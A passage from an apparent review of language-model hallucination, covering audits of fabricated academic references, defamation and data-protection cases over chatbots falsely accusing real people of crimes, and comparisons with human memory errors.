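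Sorting the list by title instead, using GPTZero's comments, gives 12 distortions, which have the title of a real paper, and 88 fabrications. But for nearly 20 of the 88, GPTZero mentions a real paper that has a similar title or that the author may have meant. For example, FreeMatch is a real method for training models on partly labelled data, introduced in a 2023 paper. The false reference keeps the name, changes the rest of the title and dates the paper to 2021. It could be a badly distorted reference to the real paper or an invented paper with a borrowed name.

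### Other audits and their rules

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, separated ordinary mistakes from inventions by hand. They first used software to pick out suspicious references from 113,588 in computing education papers. In 828, the listed authors did not seem to match those of the cited paper. Two coders found that 229 of these were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the publisher's data. Another 225 had errors in the author list, most often a missing name. Most of the rest were acceptable variants.

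The researchers then searched for the works behind those 225 references and another 239 whose titles they had failed to match. They called a reference hallucinated only if they found no valid publication for it and some of its details were demonstrably false. At the field's Technical Symposium, they confirmed 3 such references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. One hallucinated reference from another conference credits a nonexistent study of programming mistakes to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of the audit's authors. A second gives a real paper's title with three wrong authors, so the references that Denny and colleagues called hallucinated include some distorted references to real papers.

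Without such checks, software can greatly exaggerate the problem. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, searched automatically for 5,514 references from 50 surveys of AI research and failed to trace 939 of them, or 17%. He attributed 737 of these failures to text garbled during extraction from PDF files. Another 154 had a DOI that led nowhere, in some cases because the extraction had cut it short. The remaining 48, less than 1% of all the references, resembled no known work, though some may exist outside the databases he searched.

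Even careful audits would classify the same reference differently. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, always labels a reference hallucinated if two or more fields are wrong, whether or not the work exists. The table applies four of the rules to three references from the NeurIPS list.

| Rule | Goldin (chimera) | Hubara (conflation) | MuSR (distortion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder: title and authors must roughly match | Fabricated | Fabricated | Probably real, with errors |
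| Zhao and colleagues: the title must exist | Nonexistent | Exists | Exists |
| Shmatko and colleagues: no errors typical of language models | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| *CiteAudit*: no more than one wrong field | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

A rate of "hallucinated references" can therefore mean invented works alone or invented works plus damaged references to real ones.

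### What the fields reveal about the cause

Some patterns do reflect what models have learned. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that, in references to real works, titles are the most accurate field and DOIs the least, and that references to highly cited papers are more accurate. In a test described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-4o suggested references from memory, and about 90% of the real works it named were among the 10% most cited in their field. Each new citation repeats a paper's title, but many leave out the DOI, so a model has fewer chances to learn it. Many wrong DOIs and page numbers may therefore occur because the model knows a paper's title but not these details.

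Identifiers that lead to the wrong paper are weaker evidence. Ansari assigned identifier hijacking as a secondary category to 29 references and described it as a way of creating "false verifiability". But arXiv numbers its papers in sequence each month, so a made-up number in the right range will usually belong to a real paper, and a model could produce that number without remembering anything about the paper. DOIs follow less regular patterns, yet Linardon and colleagues found that 64% of the DOIs attached to GPT-4o's nonexistent works led to unrelated real articles. The model may have memorised some of these DOIs or learned how publishers number their articles.

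Human editing can produce the same patterns of error as a model. One NeurIPS reference credits "DeepFM", a real paper about predicting clicks on advertisements, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba at a conference in 2015. The authors, conference and year belong to Kingma and Ba's paper on Adam, one of the most cited works in machine learning. A model might have replaced the details of the lesser-known paper with those of the famous one. But researchers often create a new bibliography entry by copying an old one, and someone who changed only the title would get the same result.

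A writer who cites an invented title may still have had a real source in mind. Ansari counts "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation" as a total fabrication. After GPTZero published its list, the researchers who had cited it explained that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper with the same first author, Mehdi Azabou, and that the reference had gone wrong when they generated it. In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reports a similar explanation from the NeurIPS board, which suggested that authors may give a model a partial description of a paper and ask for a formatted reference.

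Authors may also change a model's output before they publish it. If they correct the journal and year of an invented reference but leave the title, a plain invention becomes a chimera. If they delete the references they can't find, the more convincing ones remain. But invented journals are rare in both unedited and published references. Walters and Wilder, who took their references directly from the chatbots, found an invented journal in 2% of fabricated articles, and the NeurIPS list has two invented journals among 100 references. The pairing of false articles with real journals therefore probably comes from the models and not from later editing.

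People could also make up references without any software, although *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* hypothesizes that they rarely do. Even when a model is clearly responsible, the fields cannot show whether it had learned the right answer. The model behind the MuSR reference might have listed the authors correctly if asked for them directly. Testing this would require knowing which model it was, what the prompt contained and whether the model had access to a search engine. GPTZero's list includes none of this information.

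Some false references are copies of older ones. Ansari traced one on the NeurIPS list, which cites a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", to the first version of a 2024 preprint, whose authors later corrected it. He suggests that a language model learned the reference from the preprint and reproduced it. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper that contains the reference are both called "NFL-BA" and both concern near-field lighting, so the preprint is probably an earlier version of the same work. If so, its authors may have reused their old bibliography, which is a simpler explanation.

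Copying between unrelated papers seems to be increasing. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already have an entry on Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Their method accepts a title as valid if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so their estimate probably misses some of the most widely copied false references.

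## False accusations against real people

A false reference mainly misleads the person who reads it, but when a chatbot invents a crime, it harms the person accused, who may never have used the chatbot. Classifying such accusations by whether the alleged event happened is more informative than calling them all distortions, although in one sense they are, since each is a false statement about a real person. An accusation is a fabrication if the event never happened. If the event is real, the chatbot may misstate the person's role in it, attribute an event from someone else's life to them, or make the event sound worse than it was.

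### Crimes that never happened

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the case that followed, ChatGPT accurately summarized parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after several more attempts it described the lawsuit anyway, as a claim that Mark Walters had embezzled money while serving as the foundation's treasurer. Walters is a radio host who never held that post, and the lawsuit did not accuse him of anything.

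The lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, so the model almost certainly got the summary wrong because it lacked the information. When it had the text, it summarized the lawsuit accurately.

The *Washington Post* reported in April 2023 that Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by law professors, with quotations from the press. The answer accused Jonathan Turley, another law professor, and cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article that the newspaper had never published. The answer also placed him at the wrong university. Turley said nobody had ever made such an accusation against him. The citation is a chimera like those in the NeurIPS papers, since it attaches a real newspaper and a real professor to an invented article.

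Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, has sued two companies. According to Dario Milo and Lia Wheeler, lawyers writing in Business Day, he discovered in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was falsely telling users that he had taken part in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and faced a criminal charge for it. He asked Meta to correct this, and sued in April 2025 after the false statements had continued for nine months.

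Robert Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), alleges that questions about him produced a false "biography". He lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025 that accused him of sexual offences and other crimes. Some also mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, noted that Google does not contend that any of the outputs are true. Starbuck says the statements have made him fear an attack on his family, and that two people approached him about what they had read.

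Four of the 22 outputs contain the false claim about the Capitol riot. Google's system could have picked up the connection from news coverage of the lawsuit Starbuck had filed against Meta a few months earlier, but no published test shows where the claim came from. The *Washington Post* had earlier found a similar case, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the false accusation against Turley and cited his own newspaper column denying it.

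In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a Utah man alleges that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, falsely connected him with sex crimes. *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports Murray's claim that the accusations appear only in the summary. Murray describes more harm than Walters did. He alleges that strangers confronted him in shops, clients cancelled contracts, and people refused to believe his denials because of what Google had shown them.

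Companies have made similar complaints. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar firm, alleges that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the firm. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of five such disputes, reports that the firm puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

### A false crime with true family details

In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that took up his case, the accusation was entirely false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Holmen said he was most scared that someone might read the answer and believe it.

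The crime is a fabrication, but the true details make the answer resemble a chimera and could lead an acquaintance to trust the rest of it. Some of those details could be lucky guesses rather than things the model had learned about Holmen's family, and noyb did not report how often they recurred. The group searched newspaper archives to check whether ChatGPT had confused him with another man, but it found no explanation.

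### Real crimes, wrong culprit

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had once helped expose a bribery scandal. In 2023 he complained that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for taking part in it. This was a distortion, because the scandal and Hood's connection with it were real but the answer reversed his role.

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on criminal trials for many years. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot, and it falsely described him as the perpetrator of several of the crimes he had covered, including child abuse. The German broadcaster SWR reported that Copilot also gave out his address and telephone number.

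In both cases, articles about the crimes would have named the man whom the chatbot later accused. A model or search system could produce these errors if it linked each man's name to the crime but lost how he was connected to it. This cause is plausible, but nobody has reported tests of the models involved. It's also unclear whether either model had learned the right answer. If ChatGPT could have named Hood when asked who exposed the scandal, it made the error despite having learned the correct fact.

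### One man's record in another man's biography

In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Jeffery Battle, who runs an aerospace education business, alleges that Bing combined his biography with that of another man, whose first name is spelled slightly differently and who had pleaded guilty in a terrorism case. Bing's summary described the business and then, after the word "However", gave the other man's prison sentence as if it were Battle's. As in the biography of Mary Holt, each part was true of a different person.

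A language model can confuse two people even when they don't share a name. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes a case in Aachen, Germany, in which people searched for why a senior doctor had left his hospital. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, answered with a serious criminal allegation. When asked follow-up questions about his dismissal, it gave a detailed account of court proceedings. The proceedings were real but concerned a different man, who had also been a university professor. The court confirmed the mix-up from its own records, so this is one of the few cases with independent evidence of where the false story came from.

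### Real records made worse

Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI answers that he says described a federal court ruling that he had committed fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had accused him of fraud and of selling digital tokens without registering the sale. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, the court ruled against him on registration but declined to rule on fraud without a trial. He then settled, paying a $100,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. The answers he describes therefore misreport a real allegation as a court finding.

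James Keene is suing Google for at least $250 million, according to 世界新聞網's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, a report in a Chinese-language newspaper. He alleges that an AI Overview described him as a triple murderer serving a life sentence, which is false. Keene once served 17 months for a cannabis offence. He spent part of his time in prison alongside a suspected serial killer, and a television series tells their story, so the AI Overview may have attributed the suspect's history to Keene.

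### How far each account has been tested

Courts have examined few of these accounts. Many come from one side of a lawsuit, and a judge who lets a lawsuit continue has not decided that its claims are true. 報新聞 checked five of the disputes on 15 November 2026 and found no report of an appeal in Walters's case or of a later ruling on Wolf River's claim.

| Person or company accused | Latest known step | Standing of the account |
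|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Court ruling based on evidence |
| Jonathan Turley | No known lawsuit | Press report |
| Robby Starbuck (Meta) | Settlement, August 2025 | Allegation, followed by an apology from a Meta executive |
| Robby Starbuck (Google) | Judge allowed the case to continue, July 2026 | Allegation, but Google does not contend that the outputs are true |
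| Murray | Transfer to federal court, May 2026 | Allegation |
| Wolf River Electric | Return to state court, January 2026 | Allegation |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Complaint to Norway's data protection authority, March 2025 | Allegation |
| Brian Hood | Legal threat dropped by February 2024 | Press reports |
| Martin Bernklau | Prosecutors declined to act, 2024 | Press reports |
| Jeffery Battle | Order sending the case to arbitration, October 2024 | Allegation |
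| Doctor in Aachen | Emergency order against Google, September 2026 | Provisional court finding |
| Sergii Grybniak | Lawsuits filed in 2026 | Allegation, with a public SEC record |
| James Keene | Mixed ruling, with permission to amend the complaint, September 2026 | Allegation |

Reports sometimes disagree about the basic legal steps. Milo and Wheeler write that Hood sued, but 報新聞, citing a 2024 newspaper report, says he sent OpenAI a legal notice and then gave up, mainly because of the cost.

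This list cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The Volokh Conspiracy counted Grybniak's suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts, but a false answer leads to a lawsuit only if someone discovers it, finds a lawyer and pays for the case. Hood's experience shows how a count of lawsuits can miss an accusation. People with public careers may also be more likely to discover what chatbots write about them, so their prominence on the list does not mean that chatbots accuse them more often.

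The cases also give little evidence of what went wrong inside the models. A complaint usually contains a few screenshots, which do not show what pages the system retrieved or how the model would answer the same question if prompted differently. Companies update their products before anyone can repeat the test. Even in the Aachen case, where the court identified the other man's proceedings, the model might have confused the two men itself, or the search engine might have given it pages about both.

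### Why Walters lost

The Georgia court that heard *Walters v. OpenAI* gave three reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour without a trial.

The first concerned whether the answer could be read as fact. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, and OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output. Riehl also knew about the real lawsuit and established within an hour and a half that the answer was wrong.

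The second was fault. Walters had to show at least negligence, meaning that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher would. He offered no evidence of what reasonable care required, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was. The court also classed Walters as a public figure in debates about guns, so he had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

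Finally, Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He also had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

Because the claim failed on all three grounds, the ruling gives limited guidance for stronger cases. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, makes this point and raises the concern that if courts judge OpenAI by the practices of an industry it leads, it will probably always meet the standard of care, while smaller companies may not. Commentators differ on the value of warnings. AEI, an American think tank, sees the result as an incentive for companies to be open about their products' faults. Milo and Wheeler expect South African courts to be less forgiving, because a disclaimer there does not make a defamatory statement harmless.

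### Invention as evidence of fault

Starbuck's lawsuit against Google differs from Walters's partly because he alleges that he warned the company repeatedly, beginning with a public post in December 2023 about its earlier chatbot, Bard. Google's legal department received two more notices, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 outputs in the lawsuit came after them. Adams also pointed out that Delaware law does not require a recipient to have believed the statement, unlike Georgia law as Google described it.

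Adams was deciding only whether the case could continue. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) emphasises how low this standard is in Delaware, where the facts alleged need only be possible. Google relied on its warnings to users, but Adams had no evidence of which warnings those users saw, so she left the question for later.

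The low standard also let Starbuck use some odd evidence. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to being deliberately biased against people like him. Google objected that he could not rely on these admissions while calling the system a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams replied that she could not assume the admissions were false at this stage. But a language model has no access to usage records unless its developer gives it that access, so the precise number could easily be another fabrication.

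Invention also raises a difficulty about fault. Courts have treated a made-up story as evidence of actual malice, and Adams applied this idea to the sources that Google's AI allegedly invented. The inference is sound for a human reporter, who knows that a source they made up does not exist, but a model can invent one without anyone at the company knowing. Starbuck will still have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible at Google knew of the false statements or acted recklessly. His notices may matter more for this than the number of invented sources.

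In June 2026, a commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, gave similar advice to people suing over AI answers. It recommended collecting evidence that others saw the false statement, believed it and acted on it, and that the company failed to correct it after a warning. Murray's complaint includes much of the evidence on belief and harm that Walters lacked, though none of it has been tested at trial.

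### True statements that add up to a false one

If a model invents a crime and no court record or news report supports the accusation, the company has little room to argue that the statement is true. If the answer misstates a real record, the dispute is about how far it departs from that record. American libel law generally tolerates small inaccuracies if the substance of a statement is true, so Google and X might argue that "a court found fraud" is close enough to "the regulator alleged fraud, and he settled". Grybniak would reply that an accusation is different from a finding. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, newspapers often face libel suits of this kind.

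Conflations are harder for users to detect because they can check each part and find it true. In May 2026 a court in Munich considered AI Overviews that connected two publishers with fraud, although none of the linked pages did so. Google argued that readers could check the sources themselves. The court rejected this and held Google directly liable, because the software had combined material from several sites into new statements. The court in Aachen adopted the same reasoning in an order that set fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It issued the order without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

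German courts do not all agree. A Berlin court treated an AI Overview as a new form of search result rather than Google's own statement. But that dispute was about trademarks, and the overview had accurately repeated what other sites said. No higher court has resolved the difference, because Google appealed the Munich ruling and then settled.

### Corrections and data-protection complaints

A person who finds a false story on a website can ask its publisher to correct it. If the story exists only in a chatbot's answers, as Murray alleges, there is no page to correct. Removing one false statement may not stop the model from producing another. After Meta removed information about Starbuck from its chatbot's written answers, its voice feature allegedly made new false claims, including that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct. A later version of ChatGPT did describe Hood's role correctly.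 That role was on public record, so a better model or a search could find it, but there is usually no article recording that an invented crime never happened.

People can also complain under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase it when it is wrong. Complainants do not have to prove malice, and the regulation covers harmless errors as well as serious accusations. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data-protection authority that ChatGPT had given the wrong birthday for a public figure, a distortion like DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. OpenAI had replied that it could block the person's data in answers to certain prompts, but could not correct the date.

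In Holmen's case, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer. noyb argued that this was not enough, because the false information might remain in the model where users could not see it. This is difficult to check, and the model may never have stored the accusation as a fact but put it together only when Holmen asked.

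Bernklau also turned to the data-protection authorities. SWR reported that the false answers disappeared after the Bavarian regulator contacted Microsoft, but came back within days. Prosecutors had already rejected his criminal complaint, saying that no real person had made the statements.

People can now use a form to ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. According to 報新聞, applicants must explain what is inaccurate and prove their identity, and OpenAI decides case by case. A successful request changes only ChatGPT's answers, so other chatbots and search engines can still repeat the claim.

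### Blocking a name

A company can also block its chatbot from writing a person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, including "Brian Hood", "Jonathan Turley" and "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

A filter like this blocks the name whether the claim is invented, distorted or true. It stops the baseless accusation against Turley. It also stops the false claim about Hood, but removes the true account of how he helped to expose the scandal. The filter affects everyone else with the same name too, and it may miss an answer that identifies someone only by job and town.

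## Comparison with errors of human memory

People also credit remarks to the wrong person and remember events that never happened. Researchers often borrow names for model errors from the study of human memory. "Confabulation" comes from neurology, and Calderon and colleagues compare facts that a model recalls only after thinking to words on the tip of one's tongue. These names can suggest that the errors have the same causes in models and people, so it matters whether both make them under the same conditions.

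The psychologist Daniel Schacter sorts human memory errors into seven "sins":

- *Transience*: memories fade with time.
- *Absent-mindedness*: a person pays too little attention to store or retrieve something.
- *Blocking*: stored information does not come to mind when the person needs it.
- *Misattribution*: a person gets the source of a memory wrong, or remembers something that did not happen.
- *Suggestibility*: leading questions or comments from others create false memories.
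- *Bias*: present beliefs and feelings reshape memories of the past.
- *Persistence*: unwanted memories keep coming back.

Schacter regards these errors as side effects of a memory that usually works well. In Guo and Li's storage theory, confident false answers similarly result from the most efficient use of limited space. But some of these errors have no counterpart in models. A model's parameters change only in training, so nothing stored in them fades with time. Zucchet and colleagues' model lost facts because it had started to learn new ones, which is closer to what psychologists call interference.

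The table matches more specific human errors with language model errors. A match counts as supported by experiment if researchers have run a version of the human experiment on models and found a similar error.

| Human error | What people do | Closest model error | Support for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list false memory | Remember a word that was not on a list but is related to the words that were | A related but wrong answer | Experiments, with mixed results |
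| Memory conjunction error | Combine parts of separate memories | Chimera or conflation | Experiment on accepting false combinations, not on producing them |
| Source error (misattribution) | Remember something but not where it came from | Wrong authorship | Analogy only |
| Tip-of-the-tongue state (blocking) | Know a word but fail to produce it | Failed recall of an encoded fact | Experiments on the outcome, not the cause |
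| Moses illusion | Answer a question without noticing a false detail in it | Accepting a false detail in a question | Experiments, mostly on old models |
| Confabulation | Sincerely report false memories, usually after brain injury | Fabrication where knowledge is missing | Analogy only |

### Words that were not on the list

In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott had people study lists of words such as "bed, rest, tired, dream", which are all associated with a word missing from the list, in this case "sleep". When people wrote down the words they remembered, they included the missing word 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another. This was about as often as they correctly recalled words from the middle of the list, according to *Encoding strategy affects false recall and recognition*.

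Two teams have adapted the procedure for language models. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models 12 lists in one message and then asked about 168 words, one at a time. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and two open models eight lists of 15 words. The table shows how often each model wrongly identified a word as being on the lists.

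| Model | Team | Missing associated word | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | de Langis | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | de Langis | 20.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Cao | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | de Langis | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | de Langis | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B | de Langis | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | Cao | 0% | 0% |

People who studied the lists that de Langis and colleagues used accepted the associated words missing from them about 70% of the time. Only Gemma 2 9B came near this rate because of the association. Qwen2 7B also came near it, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so the association did not mislead it. Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as highly consistent with the human effect, but the gap between its acceptance rates for associated and unrelated words is only 6 points, and the two open models they tested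 did not make the error at all.

In both experiments the lists stayed in the conversation while the model answered, as if the people in Roediger and McDermott's study had kept the list in front of them. The results are therefore of little use for understanding closed-book errors, which depend on the model's parameters. To copy the human experiment more closely, researchers could train a model on the lists and then ask it about them without showing them again.

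### New combinations of familiar parts

Mark Reinitz and colleagues studied memory conjunction errors in the 1990s. In a typical experiment, people study a set of words or faces and then take a recognition test in which some items combine parts of two studied items. For example, someone who has studied "toothpaste" and "hairbrush" might later claim to have seen "toothbrush". People mistake these combinations for studied items more often than they do completely new items.

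Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4.1, using pairs instead of compound words. The model read a list of statements, each placing a person in a location, and then answered questions about who was where. Half the questions contained a pair from the list, and half combined a person and a location from different pairs. With 32 pairs on the list, accuracy was 99.1% when each person and location appeared once and 91.5% when each appeared twice.

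In a larger version, the model was given 980 pairs of invented objects and locations. Each item's *fan*, the number of pairs it appears in, ranged from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 accepted 16.9% of the false combinations at a fan of 1 and 52.5% at a fan of 20, but it still recognised nearly all the real pairs (97.0% and 98.8% respectively).

Cao and colleagues compare this with two older experiments on people. Reder and Ross (1983) found that false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4. Wickelgren and Corbett (1977) found a rise from 3% to 7% as the fan went from 1 to 2, but their participants' recognition of real pairs also fell from 98% to 90%.

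This last difference bears on the cause. In ACT-R, a theory of human memory, each cue divides its influence among all the facts connected to it:

strength of the link from a cue to a fact = *S* − ln(fan)

*S* is the maximum strength. With a fan of 20, each link is about 3 units weaker than with a fan of 1, so real pairs should become harder to recognise. To check this in GPT-4.1, Cao and colleagues calculated a score from the probabilities of its two possible answers:

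evidence that a pair is old = log(probability of "old" ÷ probability of "new")

The average rose from 6.6 to 8.3 for real pairs and from −4.7 to about 0 for false combinations. At 0, the two answers are equally likely. A different family of theories, called global matching, predicts the rise for false combinations. In these theories, a pair seems more familiar the more its parts resemble everything a person has studied, whether or not the parts occurred together.

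If something similar happens in a model's parameters, a much-published author and a well-known journal could seem to belong together because each is familiar from many real references. That would fit the tendency of chimeras in published papers to name prominent authors. But GPT-4.1 judged combinations that the researchers supplied from a list in its prompt, whereas a chatbot that writes a false reference has to produce the combination itself. HALoGEN's questions about impossible meetings between historical figures come closer to testing the parameters, but they also supply the combination, and Ravichander and colleagues did not vary how many associations each person had.

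Even a close match in behaviour would not prove that models and people make the error for the same reason. *The constructive nature of memories in insects* describes conjunction errors in bumblebees and argues that more evidence is needed before anyone concludes that bees, like humans, reconstruct their memories from parts.

### Who supplied a word

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay explained many misattributions through *source monitoring*. In their account, people infer a memory's source from its features, such as how much they can see or hear in it, because the memory has no label naming its source. For example, someone who vividly remembers a speaker's face may infer that they heard a remark rather than imagined it.

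Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six open models could distinguish their own ideas from information that came from outside, which is one part of source monitoring. The user supplied both words in some word pairs, and the model made up the second word in others. The model then had to identify who had supplied the second word.

When asked immediately, every model identified all of its own words correctly. When asked after a whole block of pairs, the models correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake their own ideas for things they saw or heard.

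The models' result may reflect a bias toward one answer more than poor memory. In 376 of 400 runs, one version of Gemma 3 27B misidentified the source of every word it had supplied, as it would if it always answered that the user had supplied the word. When Ranjan and colleagues told the models after each answer whether it was right, accuracy became almost equal for the model's words and the user's words, but the average of the two stayed at about 57%.

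Because of such confusion, a chatbot that invents a reference early in a conversation might later treat it as a fact the user supplied. But the experiment does not explain why a model would credit Turing's paper to Shannon, because the models were identifying the speaker in a conversation, not the author of a work in their training text. Comparing wrong authorship to source errors therefore remains an analogy.

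### Names that do not come to mind

In 1966, Roger Brown and David McNeill studied tip-of-the-tongue states by reading out definitions of rare words and asking people for the words. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) recounts that some people could not produce a word but knew its first letter or its number of syllables. Theories of speech explain this by separating a word's meaning from its sound, so that a person can retrieve the meaning without all of the sound.

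*Before the Word* (2026) checks small language models for a similar outcome, in which a model cannot produce a name but can select it in a related task. The larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested on reverse questions had the same difficulty. *Before the Word* limits the comparison to these outcomes, because language models have no separate stage for retrieving the form of a word.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that in closed-book answers from Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty was highest at the first token and then dropped sharply. Uncertainty at that token predicted whether the answer would be correct nearly as well as the average over the whole answer. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned the answer but had trouble starting it, but also if it was guessing. Once the model has written "Stone" in reply to the question about the Boardwalk, "Roses" is an easy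 continuation, whether or not the model had learned about Oasis.

A hint can help separate these explanations. If the model completes the right answer when given its first token, it may have stored the fact. But a token can be a whole word, so this hint may reveal far more than the first sound of a word reveals to a person.

A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state also feels that they know the word but can't yet recall it, and usually keeps searching or admits to being stuck. The models in the CHOKE experiments instead gave confident wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly.

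### A mistake in the question

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this illusion in 1981. People notice the mistake more often when the wrong word is less like the right one. For example, they object more often to a question that calls the cartoon dog Snoopy a mouse than to one that calls him a cat. Psychologists conclude that people check the words of a question against memory only roughly.

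*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compared people and OpenAI models on 50 new questions of this kind. One was which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers started a new session and asked where the church was. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model correctly placed the church in Barcelona, so these errors were not due to missing knowledge.

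GPT-3's most capable version fell for the mistake in 72% of the questions and noticed it in 18%, while people fell for it in 64% and noticed it in 26%. This comparison may understate people's performance, because Hagendorff and colleagues describe checking for the relevant knowledge only in the models. An instruction to look for invalid assumptions raised the share of mistakes GPT-3 noticed from 18% to 54%. Without this instruction, ChatGPT noticed 74% and GPT-4 noticed 88%.

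*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different result for an early version of ChatGPT. The model detected 13% of the mistakes when the wrong word was close to the right one and 17% when it was less close. The difference was in the same direction as in people, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out questions that had appeared as examples in earlier papers. The low rates may be due to the instructions. Cai and colleagues told the model either to answer the question or to reply "wrong", whereas Hagendorff and colleagues let it respond freely, so it could correct the mistake and still answer.

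The models in both studies are now several generations old, but the broader problem of accepting a question's false assumptions has persisted. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports it, and Jung and Gonen found it again in 2026 with questions about invented things.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* takes its term "semantic illusion" from the Moses question, but its definition covers much more than the human illusion. Mistral-7B's answer about the Java Trench would count as one, although nothing in the question was false.

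### Memory without a remembered event

Each human experiment on word lists and combinations tests memory of an event, namely whether an item appeared in a list the person studied. A model has no comparable record of its training. It may produce the date of Shannon's paper without being able to recall which document it came from. The text of a conversation serves as a kind of record, but it is far more exact than human memory. De Langis and colleagues found that even small models could repeat lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven.

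This objection applies less to tip-of-the-tongue states and the Moses illusion. They concern general knowledge, which people also use without remembering how they acquired it. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember learning it. Closed-book questions test something more like this kind of knowledge, so these two errors are probably better comparisons for the errors models make on such questions.

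Another difference is that a model's training rewards likely text and may reward guessing. Roediger and McDermott's participants could leave out any word they were unsure of, yet they still wrote down "sleep", which was not on their list. So pressure to answer does not explain their false memories, though it may explain many of a chatbot's inventions.

Cao and colleagues see more similarity between human memory and language models. They cite a theory that human memory has adapted to predict which information a person will need next, and point out that this goal is formally close to predicting the next token. Similar goals could lead to similar errors. However, a person trying to find a meeting needs its true location, while pretraining only trains a model to predict the words in a document, whether or not they are true.

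### Confabulation in patients and in models

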